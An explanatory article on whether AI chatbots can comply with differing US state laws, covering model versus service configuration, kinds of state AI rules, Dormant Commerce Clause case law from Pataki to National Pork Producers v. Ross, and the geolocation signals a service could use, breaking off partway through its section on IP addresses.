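# Can AI models follow different rules in different jurisdictions?

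## What it means for an AI model to follow local rules

An AI chatbot answers people in every US state, and in many countries, from the same pool of servers, but the laws on what it may say to them differ by jurisdiction. Within the United States, these laws vary by state because Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI framework as of September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In health care alone, state legislatures introduced more than 280 AI bills in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026).

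People disagree about whether one model can obey each of these laws only where it applies. On one side, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, warned in a post on X on December 8, 2025 that state-by-state regulation could leave companies with "50 different AI models for 50 different states" (Benzinga, *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology*, 2025). The conservative media group MRC Free Speech America (2025) quoted more of the post, in which Sacks argued that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. Sacks concluded that this is interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

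The opposing view predates most of the AI laws. In *State Regulation of Online Behavior*, the law professors Goldsmith and Volokh (2023) argued that a state's power to regulate internet services should generally depend on geolocation, which means estimating where a user or device physically is. If a service can reliably and cheaply tell which state a user is in, it can "apply the proper state law to each user", or block users from states whose laws it wants to avoid. (A published reply, *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, quotes the passage in full.) They thought services could already do much of this, and in *Geographical Information and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, they wrote of "the pervasive reality of geolocation and filtering services on the internet".

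Both statements could be true, because Sacks was talking about models, while Goldsmith and Volokh were talking about services. A service can change from place to place while the model inside it stays the same.

### The model and the service around it

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further so that it answers questions usefully and declines some requests. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. When somebody types a question, a computer uses the weights to produce an answer a fragment at a time. The file doesn't record where the person is, and the computer uses the same weights for a question from Reno as for one from Sacramento. The answers will differ by place only if the input includes the place or if other software changes something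 before or after the model runs.

That other software makes up a good deal of any chatbot. It includes the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, the filters that catch certain questions or answers, the labels on the screen and the age check at sign-up. "50 different AI models" could therefore mean 50 sets of weights, each trained from scratch, or 50 configurations of a single set of weights. Training 50 sets would be an extremely expensive way to comply with local rules. Configuring one set 50 ways would cost far less, and is closer to what an online shop does when it charges each customer the sales tax of the customer's own state.

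Who can configure a model depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on a company's own servers, so the company can inspect and change every request. The developer of an open-weight model has published the model file, so anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run it privately, and the developer then sees neither the question nor the answer. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) considers a developer that forbids the use of its open model in New York, and argues that getting around the ban is "so trivially easy" that the developer would struggle to enforce it. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, and they oppose many of the state bills, but the technology supports their claim on this point.

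Users often reach a hosted model through two companies. In an AI companion app, for example, the user's message goes first to the deployer, the business that built the app. The deployer's server adds its own instructions and forwards everything to the provider, the company that makes the model available. The provider runs the model and sends the answer back the same way. (One company can play both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.) The deployer may have the user's billing address, date of birth and phone location, while the provider may see only a request from the deployer's server, which could be in Virginia wherever the user is.

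California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, makes a business responsible for compliance even if it builds its chatbot on another company's model, as the law firm Gunderson Dettmer explains in *California SB 243*. But that business cannot retrain the model and may not know how the provider's filters work. Another law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, therefore advises such businesses to rewrite their vendor contracts so that the vendor must comply too.

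### Four steps to compliance

To obey a local rule, a company has to find out which law applies to a request, know what that law requires, change the system's behavior to comply, and be able to show that the change works. It can fail at any of these steps, and people arguing about "patchworks" of local rules often don't distinguish between them.

Learning which law applies is largely a matter of finding out facts about the user. *Department of Justice Request for Information on State Laws* (September 15, 2025), a filing by NetChoice, a trade association that sues states over internet laws, discusses age-verification laws for social media. It reports that the social network Bluesky blocked all Mississippi internet addresses rather than comply with that state's law. Bluesky had to work out, at least roughly, who was in Mississippi to do this, yet NetChoice also writes that companies "simply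 cannot implement real-time geofencing". NetChoice makes a stronger objection in the same sentence, that companies cannot maintain a separate platform for each state. Knowing a user's location does nothing to reduce the cost of changing the service for each state.

Working out what the law requires is mostly a job for lawyers, and it is a big one. The compliance website AI Law Tracker was following 1,288 laws in July 2026. Some requirements also conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave an example at a conference in Washington on December 1, 2026. He pointed to laws that require age verification while restricting the personal information a company could use to do it. In other areas, no standard exists yet. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition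 for Health AI, asked whether 95 percent accuracy is good enough for software that detects sepsis, or 80, or 70. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he told the audience at a *Newsweek* summit, according to Tanner.

Even specialists can misdescribe a law. New York's RAISE Act is about safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) correctly says, but NetChoice's filing describes it as a law on hiring software that calls for bias audits.

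Still, companies have coped with differing state privacy laws. By NetChoice's own count, at least 18 states had comprehensive privacy laws in 2025. Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with industry members, told Axios (2024) that "most companies are able to build out a compliance operation" that covers the variations, and that the laws agreed with each other more than many people had expected. Lamont was speaking of privacy laws, though, and the AI laws cover a much wider range of subjects.

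Changing a model's behavior to follow a local rule can cost a company very little or enough to ruin it, depending on the method. Elon Musk's company xAI, in its suit against Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination, says that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" its Grok model. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg summarizes the possibilities as ranging from hard-coding extra guardrails to re-weighting the training data. A company can turn on a guardrail in one state only, but re-weighting the training data affects everyone who uses the resulting set of weights. Perault and Ramaswamy write that startups "can't easily wall off products from individual states". That may well be true of a company with five engineers and no lawyer, but it is much less persuasive as a claim about the largest providers.

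Someone also has to check whether models follow local rules. From July 1, 2027, companies under SB 243 must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Illinois legislators went further by requiring an independent auditor for developers of advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But that auditor reviews whether a developer follows its own policies, so a clean audit would be little evidence that a chatbot follows Illinois law in Illinois. Schruers said at the December conference that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. Compliance is harder to check for language models than for most software, because the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Testing therefore gives a failure rate, but a statute that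 simply forbids something doesn't specify an acceptable rate.

### Four kinds of rule

How hard these steps are depends on what the law requires. The simplest rules require a disclosure. Under New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human and must have safety protocols for users in crisis. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it. A company unsure where its users are could show the notice to everyone, with very little downside for users outside New York.

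Limits on outputs are harder to apply everywhere, because people elsewhere lose a service that their local law may allow. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in effect since July 1, 2025, forbids companies from offering people in Nevada an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. It also forbids them from knowingly programming a system to present itself as a therapist. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. Unlike a product sold as an AI therapist, a general chatbot that happens to comfort someone is probably outside the ban on offering such a system, since nobody specifically programmed it for therapy. The word "knowingly" also gives the chatbot's company some protection if the model makes a stray claim to be a counselor.

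Other rules protect a class of user, most often minors. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators, among other things, to tell children that they are talking to an AI (Mayer Brown, 2025). To apply the rule correctly, a company needs to know the user's age and state, and a mistake about either can put it in breach. Mistakes can be expensive because users can sue for damages, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

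All of these are behavioral rules, which govern what happens in an interaction. Developer duties instead concern how a company trains, tests, documents or releases a model. The RAISE Act, which AI Law Tracker lists as taking effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers of large advanced models to have protocols against catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack or a large-scale hack. California's similar SB 53 already binds developers. Geolocation doesn't help with such duties, because a developer can't test a model before release for users in only one state. Sacks's worry applies more strongly here than it does to a notice on a screen, although the result would be one model under several sets of paperwork rather than fifty models.

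### Which facts bring a person under a law

Each of these laws also has to define its reach, and legislatures have used different facts to do it. Nevada's therapy ban protects "a person in this State", so it depends on physical presence. SB 243 looks similar. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes it as defining an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot available to "a user in the state". But Gunderson Dettmer, paraphrasing that definition for clients, writes of a "California-based consumer", which sounds more like someone who lives there, a difference that matters mainly when people travel.

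Colorado's law depends on residence, at least as xAI reads it. The company complains that the law applies whenever an AI system affects a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction takes place, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). Other laws depend on where a company offers its service. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". Perault and Ramaswamy observe that this wording could cover a developer with no New York customers if another business built a New York service on its model. Some laws depend on where a decision takes effect. Illinois has had a law on AI in employment since January 1, 2026, and the job's location is a more natural test for such a law than the applicant's location at the time of rejection.

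Suppose a woman who lives in Sacramento opens an app built to act as her therapist while on holiday in Las Vegas. Nevada's law applies because she is in Nevada, regardless of her home address, so the company may not make the app available to her there. It is less clear whether California's SB 243 still protects her, assuming the app also counts as a companion chatbot. She is no longer "a user in the state", but that phrase defines which companies are operators, and the app's maker is still one because it has other users in California. A court could read the law's duties as covering the company's users generally or only those in California at the time. A California law written the way xAI describes Colorado's would clearly still cover her. If she applies from Las Vegas for a job in Chicago, and the employer screens applicants with AI, Illinois law may also apply.

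Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, argued for national rules by asking whether a Pennsylvanian who visits Texas, Ohio or New York would find a different messaging app at each state border. The app quite possibly would change if each state's law applied to everyone present in the state. If the laws applied only to residents, the app would stay the same for the whole trip, but the company would have to know where the user lives, which it can't determine from a phone's current location.

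## How US courts have judged state internet laws

US courts were judging state rules for online services long before language model chatbots existed. In 1997 a federal judge in New York ruled that only Congress could regulate what people communicate over the internet. The judge relied heavily on the fact that websites at the time could not tell which state their visitors were in. Websites can now guess this fairly well. Lawyers have argued since then about how much that changes the legal analysis, and a company that challenges a state's AI rules on the grounds that its service is national will have to argue about it too.

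The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The text doesn't forbid states to regulate it too, but the Supreme Court has long held that they may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress hasn't acted. This implied limit is called the Dormant Commerce Clause. Congress can lift the limit by authorizing states to regulate, or it can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. The Dormant Commerce Clause appeals to companies that dislike a state law because they can invoke it without waiting for Congress to act.

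### The tests

Two of the tests that Goldsmith and Volokh set out are settled. One is that a state may not discriminate, which in practice means that it may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. A California law that exempted chatbots built in the state would fail this test. The companion and safety laws described above treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike, so the test poses little threat to them.

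Under the other settled test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. The word "clearly" favors the state, and a company has to show much more than that compliance costs money. In *Pike*, an Arizona official had stopped a grower from trucking its loose cantaloupes to a packing plant 31 miles away in California, so the company would have had to build a $200,000 plant in Arizona. The state wanted the melons packed in Arizona so that buyers would know where they came from. The Supreme Court thought this benefit far too small to justify the expense.

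Judges and scholars have disagreed for decades about whether there is a separate rule against extraterritoriality, meaning state control of conduct outside the state. The broad language behind such a rule comes from *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut required out-of-state beer shippers to affirm that their prices were no higher than in bordering states, so a brewer setting a price in Massachusetts had to consider its Connecticut price too. The Supreme Court struck the law down in terms that applied well beyond beer prices. It wrote that the critical question was whether a law's practical effect is "to control conduct beyond the boundaries of the State". It also told judges to consider what would happen if many or all states passed similar laws. Some lower courts later turned that idea into a further test, under which a state law fails if it exposes a business to inconsistent regulations.

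Taken literally, these sentences would invalidate many ordinary state laws. McDonald's has to write different franchise contracts for different states, presumably mostly at its headquarters. Conagra may need different disclaimers on its cooking oil. A company often finds it simplest to use one contract or label that satisfies the strictest state, and that state then in effect controls what the company does in the other forty-nine. Goldsmith and Volokh, who give these examples, conclude that the broad language in *Healy* "cannot be taken seriously". They would fold both of the disputed tests into the two settled ones.

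But judges hearing challenges to internet laws took the language seriously, and the most influential of them did so in a case about pornography.

### *Pataki* and the visitor nobody could locate

In 1996 New York made it a felony to use a computer to send sexual material "harmful to minors" to a minor. Libraries, booksellers, an online art gallery and the American Civil Liberties Union sued, and in June 1997 Judge Loretta Preska blocked the law in *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki*.

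Preska rejected the state's argument that the law covered only communications within New York. She found no such limit in the text. The law's supporters had also campaigned on the case of a man in Seattle who wrote to a thirteen-year-old in Westchester County, and a law limited to communications within New York could not have applied to him. Most importantly, Preska found that no communication on the internet was purely local. A person who put up a web page could not keep New Yorkers out or tell which state a visitor came from, and an email between two New Yorkers might pass through several other states.

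The extraterritoriality ruling followed from this. Preska imagined an artist in California who wants to show a picture to a possible buyer in Oregon. If the artist posts it online, a child in New York may see it, and the artist risks prosecution in New York for something that both California and Oregon allow. Preska quoted *Healy* at length and held that New York had projected its law into other states, which made the law invalid whatever its benefits.

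Preska then applied the Pike test in case that reasoning was wrong. She found that protecting children was clearly a legitimate aim, but that the law did little to further it. It could not reach the large share of material that came from abroad, and other statutes already covered obscenity, child pornography and the luring of children. An investigator from the attorney general's office testified that in more than 600 hours of work on online crime he had found two cases that fell outside the child pornography laws, and neither led to a prosecution. Preska weighed this small benefit against a burden she called extreme. The artist Rudolf Kinsky had taken several pictures off his web page for fear of the law, and the director of a library system told the court about being afraid of arrest.

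The last part of the analysis concerned inconsistent regulations. In the 1940s the Supreme Court had struck down an Arizona limit on the length of trains, which forced railroads to break up long trains before they entered the state. Preska treated the internet as another railroad, and thought its users worse off than railroads were. A train crew can uncouple cars at the border and a truck driver can go around Illinois, but a person posting online could not avoid any state. That person therefore had to obey "the state with the most stringent standard" or keep quiet. This is an early judicial statement of what the present debate calls the strictest common denominator, and Preska offered it as a consequence of technology: people would follow the strictest rule everywhere because they had no means of following it anywhere in particular. (One footnote recalls a real instance. German pornography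 laws had led the online service CompuServe to close off discussion groups, and it did so for all its subscribers because it could not cut off only the Germans.)

Most of this reasoning no longer applies if a website can identify New Yorkers. The Californian artist could block visitors from New York and still sell to people in Oregon. The law would still do little about foreign pornography, but the burden weighed against that small benefit would be much lighter. The statute's drafting also mattered. According to the opening part of Preska's opinion, the law gave a defense to people who made reasonable efforts to check a reader's age or keep minors out. The lack of a similar defense for people who tried to keep their material out of New York probably seemed unimportant in 1997, since nobody knew how to keep it out.

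Preska's argument about community standards still holds. New York's definition of harmful material referred to the prevailing standards of the adult community, and communities differ. The play *Angels in America* won a Pulitzer Prize and two Tony awards in New York, while in Charlotte, North Carolina, the county commission withdrew arts funding after an outcry over a production. Preska pointed out that if all fifty states copied New York's law word for word, people would still face fifty different obligations. A teacher who knows that a reader is in Charlotte still can't tell whether a jury there would object to a quotation from the play.

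Three federal appeals courts followed *Pataki* in cases about similar state laws on sexual material. The Tenth Circuit ruled against New Mexico's law in 1999, the Second Circuit against Vermont's in 2003 and the Fourth Circuit against Virginia's in 2004. The Second Circuit went furthest, predicting that courts would soon place the internet among the subjects that need a single national rule. But each court also held that the law violated the First Amendment, so all three laws would have failed even without the Commerce Clause.

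### Courts that asked whether a business could tailor its service

Laws on commerce fared better than laws on speech, even in the same years. In 2001 the Washington Supreme Court upheld a state law against commercial email with misleading subject lines or disguised origins. The law applied when the sender knew or had reason to know that the recipient lived in Washington, which the sender could find out by asking the registrant of the domain name in the recipient's email address. The court added that the law required only truthfulness. No other state required spam to be deceptive, so a sender who was truthful everywhere would not break any state's law. In 2002 a California appeals court upheld California's spam law, noting that it applied only to email that reached California residents through equipment in the state. The Washington court's reasoning about truthfulness would also help a state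 defend a rule that chatbots must disclose that they are not human.

The Tenth Circuit had followed *Pataki* in 1999, but in 2008 it upheld a Kansas law that required a license to make payday loans to the state's residents. Quik Payday, an online lender in Utah, had argued that a state could not regulate loans over the internet. Anyone can view a web page about sex, but a lender deals with one borrower at a time and asks for an address before sending money, so Quik Payday knew which of its customers lived in Kansas.

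In these cases the business learned the location through its ordinary dealings. In *Greater Los Angeles Agency on Deafness v. CNN* (2014), the Ninth Circuit considered a business that would have to do something new. A group representing deaf people sued under California's disability law, seeking captions on CNN.com's videos. CNN objected that because it had one website for the whole country, a California rule would govern what everyone saw. In a passage that Goldsmith and Volokh quote, the court replied that the evidence showed CNN could offer captions to visitors from California without changing the rest of the site. CNN already served different home pages to different countries and had not explained why it couldn't do the same for one state.

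That finding is almost the reverse of Preska's, and it rests on a better factual record. The case also shows that the legal point has little to do with what a business will choose. Most of the expense of captioning a video is in writing the captions, so hiding them from viewers in Nevada would save almost nothing. CNN would have had good reason to show them to the whole country, and for Commerce Clause purposes that would have been CNN's decision rather than California's.

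The Sixth Circuit relied on a similar distinction in *Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021), although the sellers in that case could not set different prices for different states. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kentucky's attorney general investigated Kentucky merchants for charging excessive prices on Amazon. The merchants' trade group argued that a seller on Amazon set a single national price, so Kentucky's limit would also apply in effect to sales in every other state. A trial judge agreed and blocked the investigations, but the appeals court reversed. It reasoned that Kentucky was applying its law to Kentucky sellers' sales to Kentucky buyers, and that any effects in other states resulted from how Amazon had chosen to organize its marketplace.

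This ruling ought to worry small businesses that build chatbots on other companies' models. Suppose a provider offers a model with one set of filters for the whole country, and one of these businesses complains that it cannot comply with California's rules without also imposing them on customers in Ohio. The business is in much the same position as the merchants were, so by the Sixth Circuit's reasoning its complaint is against the provider rather than California.

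The Supreme Court considered the burden of complying with many local rules in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), a sales tax case. South Dakota required out-of-state sellers to collect its tax once they made more than $100,000 of sales, or 200 separate sales, in the state in a year. An older precedent had exempted sellers with no physical presence in the state, partly so that they would not have to deal with thousands of local tax authorities. The Court overruled that precedent by five votes to four and observed that affordable software might eventually make compliance easier. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Goldsmith and Volokh, 2023) cites the case as upholding the tax law because such software exists. This slightly overstates the ruling, because the Court sent any remaining Commerce Clause objections back to the state's courts. The Court also relied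 on other features of South Dakota's system. The state exempted small sellers, shared standard definitions with other states, paid for the software, and protected sellers who used it from audit liability.

Sales tax law is also unusually easy to put into software, because a program can look up the rate from the delivery address and the type of product. It cannot look up whether a remark is defamatory, or whether a chatbot has presented itself as a therapist, even if it has the user's address.

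### What the pork case changed

Because of *Healy*, all of these courts had to explain why the law before them did not control conduct elsewhere. The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) largely removed that need. California voters had passed Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. California imports almost all the pork it eats, according to Justia's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), so most of the cost of the larger pens would fall on farmers in other states. The law therefore has an obvious practical effect on conduct outside California.

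The producers argued that this effect alone made the law invalid, or nearly so. All nine Justices rejected that "almost per se" rule, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that many state laws, maybe most, affect behavior elsewhere in a national market. He read *Healy* and the other price cases as being about states that deliberately discriminated against outsiders' economic interests. Preska's extraterritoriality ruling in *Pataki* depended on a broader reading of those cases, so that part of her opinion would no longer be valid law even if websites still could not tell where their visitors were.

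The producers also lost under the Pike test, but the Justices disagreed on two questions. One was whether the producers had described a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The other was whether judges can weigh a financial burden against a moral benefit such as less cruelty to pigs.

| Justices | Substantial burden? | Can judges weigh it? | Result under Pike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
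| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to the lower court |

Five Justices thus thought the burden substantial, six thought judges could do the weighing, and the producers still lost five to four. A challenger with stronger facts could reasonably hope to do better. Before the Supreme Court ruled, Judge Sandra Ikuta of the Ninth Circuit wrote that the Dormant Commerce Clause was "not yet a dead letter" but was moving that way. Denning (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, quotes her remark and acknowledges that the Justices' divided opinions might seem at first glance to support it, but uses the article's subtitle to declare only extraterritoriality dead and to wish the rest of the doctrine a long life.

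Goldsmith and Volokh argue that lower courts must follow the opinion that rests on the narrowest ground for the result, and that this is the one in which Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan found no sufficient burden. Those four Justices relied on an older case, in which Maryland had banned oil producers from running gas stations. The Court held in that case that the Commerce Clause does not protect a business's preferred structure or methods of operation. The four applied this to pork producers, who could give all their pigs more room, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. An AI company facing a state law on chatbots has the same choices, and under this opinion its preference for running one national service is irrelevant.

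Goldsmith and Volokh had taken that position before the decision, so they are not neutral readers of it. Their argument that the opinion helps the states is persuasive, but challengers still have some arguments. A majority agreed that the Pike test still guards against hidden discrimination and protects what the cases call the instrumentalities of interstate transportation, such as trucks and trains. Goldsmith and Volokh reply that state internet laws mostly regulate content, and that a social media post is not an instrumentality of transportation. A challenger would have to revive Preska's comparison of the internet with a railroad, and would have a better chance against a law about network equipment than against one about what a chatbot tells a teenager.

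Some lower courts still apply the doctrine of extraterritoriality. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit upheld an order against a Minnesota law on generic drug prices because the law controlled prices in sales between drug companies outside Minnesota. Like the law in *Healy*, it regulated prices. A rule about conversations with users in the state neither regulates prices nor reaches transactions that take place wholly outside the state.

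### *Paxton* and the rulings of 2025

Many people who expect the courts to abandon the internet rulings of the 1990s point to the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Texas had required websites with a large share of sexual material to check that their visitors were adults. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three, but it had agreed to decide only a First Amendment question, whether the burden on adult visitors violated their freedom of speech.

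The opponents of the Texas law relied on two earlier decisions against federal laws on online pornography. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Court had found that senders mostly had no effective way to keep minors out without also shutting out adults. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), it relied on factual findings from 1999. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority in *Paxton*, called it "misleading in the extreme" to assume that these decisions settled the matter just because they too dealt with the internet. Only two in five American households were online in 1999, mostly over telephone lines, whereas 95 percent of American teenagers had access to a smartphone by 2024.

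Most of this passage is about how easily children can now find pornography, and much less is about how well a website can identify its visitors. The Supreme Court did accept that checking government identification or transaction records was an established way to verify age, already in use on pornographic sites. But Thomas did not find that websites can reliably tell Texans from Oklahomans, and he didn't need to, because nobody in the case sought relief on that ground. The majority also set the older cases aside for a legal reason, because they involved outright bans on speech between adults, while Texas only asked adults to prove their age.

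Any effect of *Paxton* on the Commerce Clause therefore has to be inferred. The inference is reasonable because *Pataki* and *Reno* were decided within a week of each other, and Preska took much of her description of the internet from the trial court's findings in the *Reno* litigation. If the Supreme Court considers that description out of date for the First Amendment, a lower court may well consider it out of date for the Commerce Clause. But *Paxton* doesn't overrule *Pataki*, and a state defending an AI law would still have to prove what geolocation can do. It would also have a separate First Amendment problem. The Court applied a fairly lenient standard to the Texas law because minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them. Most of what a chatbot says to a teenager isn't obscene for minors, so a state that limits it may face a much stricter standard.

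Appeals courts considered several other state internet laws in 2025, and those cases were also mainly about free speech. Mississippi requires social networks to check users' ages and get a parent's consent for minors. The Fifth Circuit allowed the state to enforce this against NetChoice's members during the litigation, and in August the Supreme Court declined to intervene, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi about a week later. In September the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of a law that restricts personalized feeds for minors, but blocked a provision on displaying "like" counts. In November the Eleventh Circuit allowed Florida to enforce its limits on young people's social media accounts during an appeal. These courts had to decide how far a state may restrict speech, not whether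 a company can confine its compliance to that state.

The 2025 ruling most relevant to location is *Briskin v. Shopify*, in which the full Ninth Circuit considered whether a Californian could sue a Canadian company in California. Brandon Briskin had used his phone to buy clothes from an online shop, and Shopify handled the payment. Briskin alleged that Shopify had also put tracking software on the phone without permission. Shopify answered that it treated shoppers everywhere the same and had not singled out California. The court let the suit go ahead, partly because Shopify knew that the phone was in California when it did these things, or learned it shortly afterward. The case concerned a court's power over a defendant, not the Commerce Clause, but Shopify's argument resembled the one that won in *Pataki*, that an online business operates everywhere and so has no particular location.

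### Does geolocation make state laws easier to obey?

Goldsmith and Volokh would turn this trend in the cases into a general rule that a state's power depends on geolocation. They add that the state should demand only reasonable efforts, a condition that *Pataki* shows to be important. A company that tries to locate its users correctly would then not be liable for each mistake. Without such a defense, a law would punish errors that no technology can eliminate.

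The law professor David Post answered them in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, and his main objection is that they have solved the easy part of the problem. Post imagines a social network in Kansas called SafeBook. A user in Bethesda, Maryland, posts a job advertisement that offers a salary "based on age and experience", asks for a photograph, insults Elon Musk and Elvis Presley, and adds that Scientologists need not apply. A user in Petaluma, California, logs on. May SafeBook show the advertisement? Geolocation tells SafeBook to look up the laws of Maryland and California, and of the counties and towns concerned. It doesn't tell SafeBook what those laws are, or how they apply to an insult about Elvis. (Post puts Petaluma in "Santa Rosa County", though California has no county of that name, and calls Bethesda an incorporated township, which it isn't. If a law professor can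 lose track of the jurisdictions in a two-person example, he may have a point.)

The example overstates SafeBook's difficulty in one respect. A federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Act, protects websites from most liability for what their users post, so SafeBook could usually show the advertisement without researching anything. Goldsmith and Volokh chose a publisher's own articles for their first examples to avoid this complication. Post's example fits a chatbot better than a social network, because a chatbot's answers are not obviously another person's posts, and it is much less clear that Section 230 protects the company that runs the chatbot.

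Post argues that geolocation makes the burden heavier. In 1997 SafeBook had no need to learn New York's indecency law, because it could not tell who was in New York and the courts would not enforce the law against it. Once it can locate its users, SafeBook, like every other website with readers across the country, has to comply with the laws of New York, Tennessee, Texas and everywhere else, or block users in those places.

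This compares obeying the law today with being excused from it in 1997, so it does not fairly test the effect of geolocation. Preska excused websites because obeying New York's law would have meant applying it worldwide. A website that had to obey the same law today could apply it only to New Yorkers, so geolocation has made that law easier to obey. But Post is right about the total burden, because if courts uphold every law that a service can apply locally, services will have many more laws to obey, and the work saved on each may be small compared with the work of learning them all.

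Both sides can therefore be right about the facts, and in that case the doctrine favors Goldsmith and Volokh. Under the Pike test, courts consider the burden of the particular law before them, so a company has no obvious way to challenge the combined burden of a thousand laws. The natural basis for such a challenge was the passage in *Healy* where the Court told judges to imagine every state passing a similar law, but Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that a separate test for inconsistent regulations survived the pork case. They also treat legal research as an ordinary cost of doing business in a federal system. They describe well what the courts tolerate, but they don't show that this cost is low, especially for a company with five employees.

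Post's objection matters more for some laws than for others. A rule that companion chatbots must periodically remind children that they are talking to a machine is closer to sales tax than to libel. A lawyer can read it once, an engineer can turn it into a setting, and the company can apply that setting to every child in the state without revisiting it. Rules that depend on the meaning of each answer, as defamation law does, are much more like the SafeBook advertisement. A company can also cap its costs by leaving a state, which it can do without learning much about the state's law. The people there then lose the service, and the Commerce Clause, as the four Justices in the pork case read it, does not address that loss.

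The two sides' other SafeBook example involves a conflict that legal research can't remove. Suppose Wisconsin forbids discrimination against people with criminal records and applies this to social networks, while SafeBook bars people with certain convictions from talking to minors or posting in areas for children. If Wisconsin protects only conversations among people in Wisconsin, SafeBook can comply by showing those users to each other and hiding them from everyone else. If Wisconsin also protects its users' right to talk to people in Iowa, some Iowans will meet users whom SafeBook had promised to keep away. Post quotes Goldsmith and Volokh as admitting that this is a "harder question", though they still side with Wisconsin. Geolocation can't resolve the conflict, because a conversation between people in two states takes place in both.

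Chatbots mostly avoid this problem because a conversation usually includes only one human, so giving a user in Madison a different answer doesn't affect a user in Des Moines. In this respect, a hosted chatbot is an easier case for state regulation than the social networks Goldsmith and Volokh had in mind.

Post also denies that SafeBook is "in Wisconsin" at all. He argues that Disney World must follow Florida's laws, not Wisconsin's, when a family from Milwaukee visits, even if the staff can see from the family's driver's licenses where they live. He asks why a website in Kansas should be different. But the family went to Florida, while SafeBook's user never left home, and states have always been able to regulate what businesses send to people within their borders. Post's comparison is much stronger against a law that follows residents wherever they go, which is how xAI reads Colorado's,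 because that would be like applying Wisconsin's rules to Wisconsin tourists at Disney World. Geolocation would also be much less help to a state defending such a law, because it does not show where a user lives.

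## How a service works out where a user is

A service has to infer which state's law applies to a user from signals. Most of these describe a device or a network connection, and a few come from what the user once typed into a form. Some signals show where the user is, and others suggest where the user lives. A law may depend on either, so an accurate signal can still be the wrong one to use for a particular law.

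### The signals

| Signal | What it measures | Who can see it | How it fails | Presence or residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where a database places the network connection | Every server the device contacts directly | Coarse or outdated entries, shared addresses, VPNs | Presence, roughly |
| GPS | The device's own position | The device, and apps with the user's permission | Refusal, poor reception indoors, spoofing software | Presence |
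| Wi-Fi and cell towers | Which known transmitters are nearby | The operating system, apps with permission and, for towers, the phone carrier | Routers that have moved, towers that serve both sides of a border | Presence |
| Billing address | Where a customer's bank sends the bills | The company that takes the payment | Free accounts, recent moves, a parent's or employer's card | Usually residence |
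| Account declaration | What the user says | The company that runs the account | Lies and old answers | Whichever the form asks for |
| Operating-system settings | Time zone, language, chosen region | Apps and, in part, websites | Too coarse for states, and easy to change | A hint of either |

An IP address is the number a server uses to send its reply to a user. The number doesn't contain a location, so companies such as MaxMind and IPinfo sell databases that match each range of addresses to a place. Looking up an address takes a fraction of a second and needs no permission, which makes it the natural first step for a geoblock.

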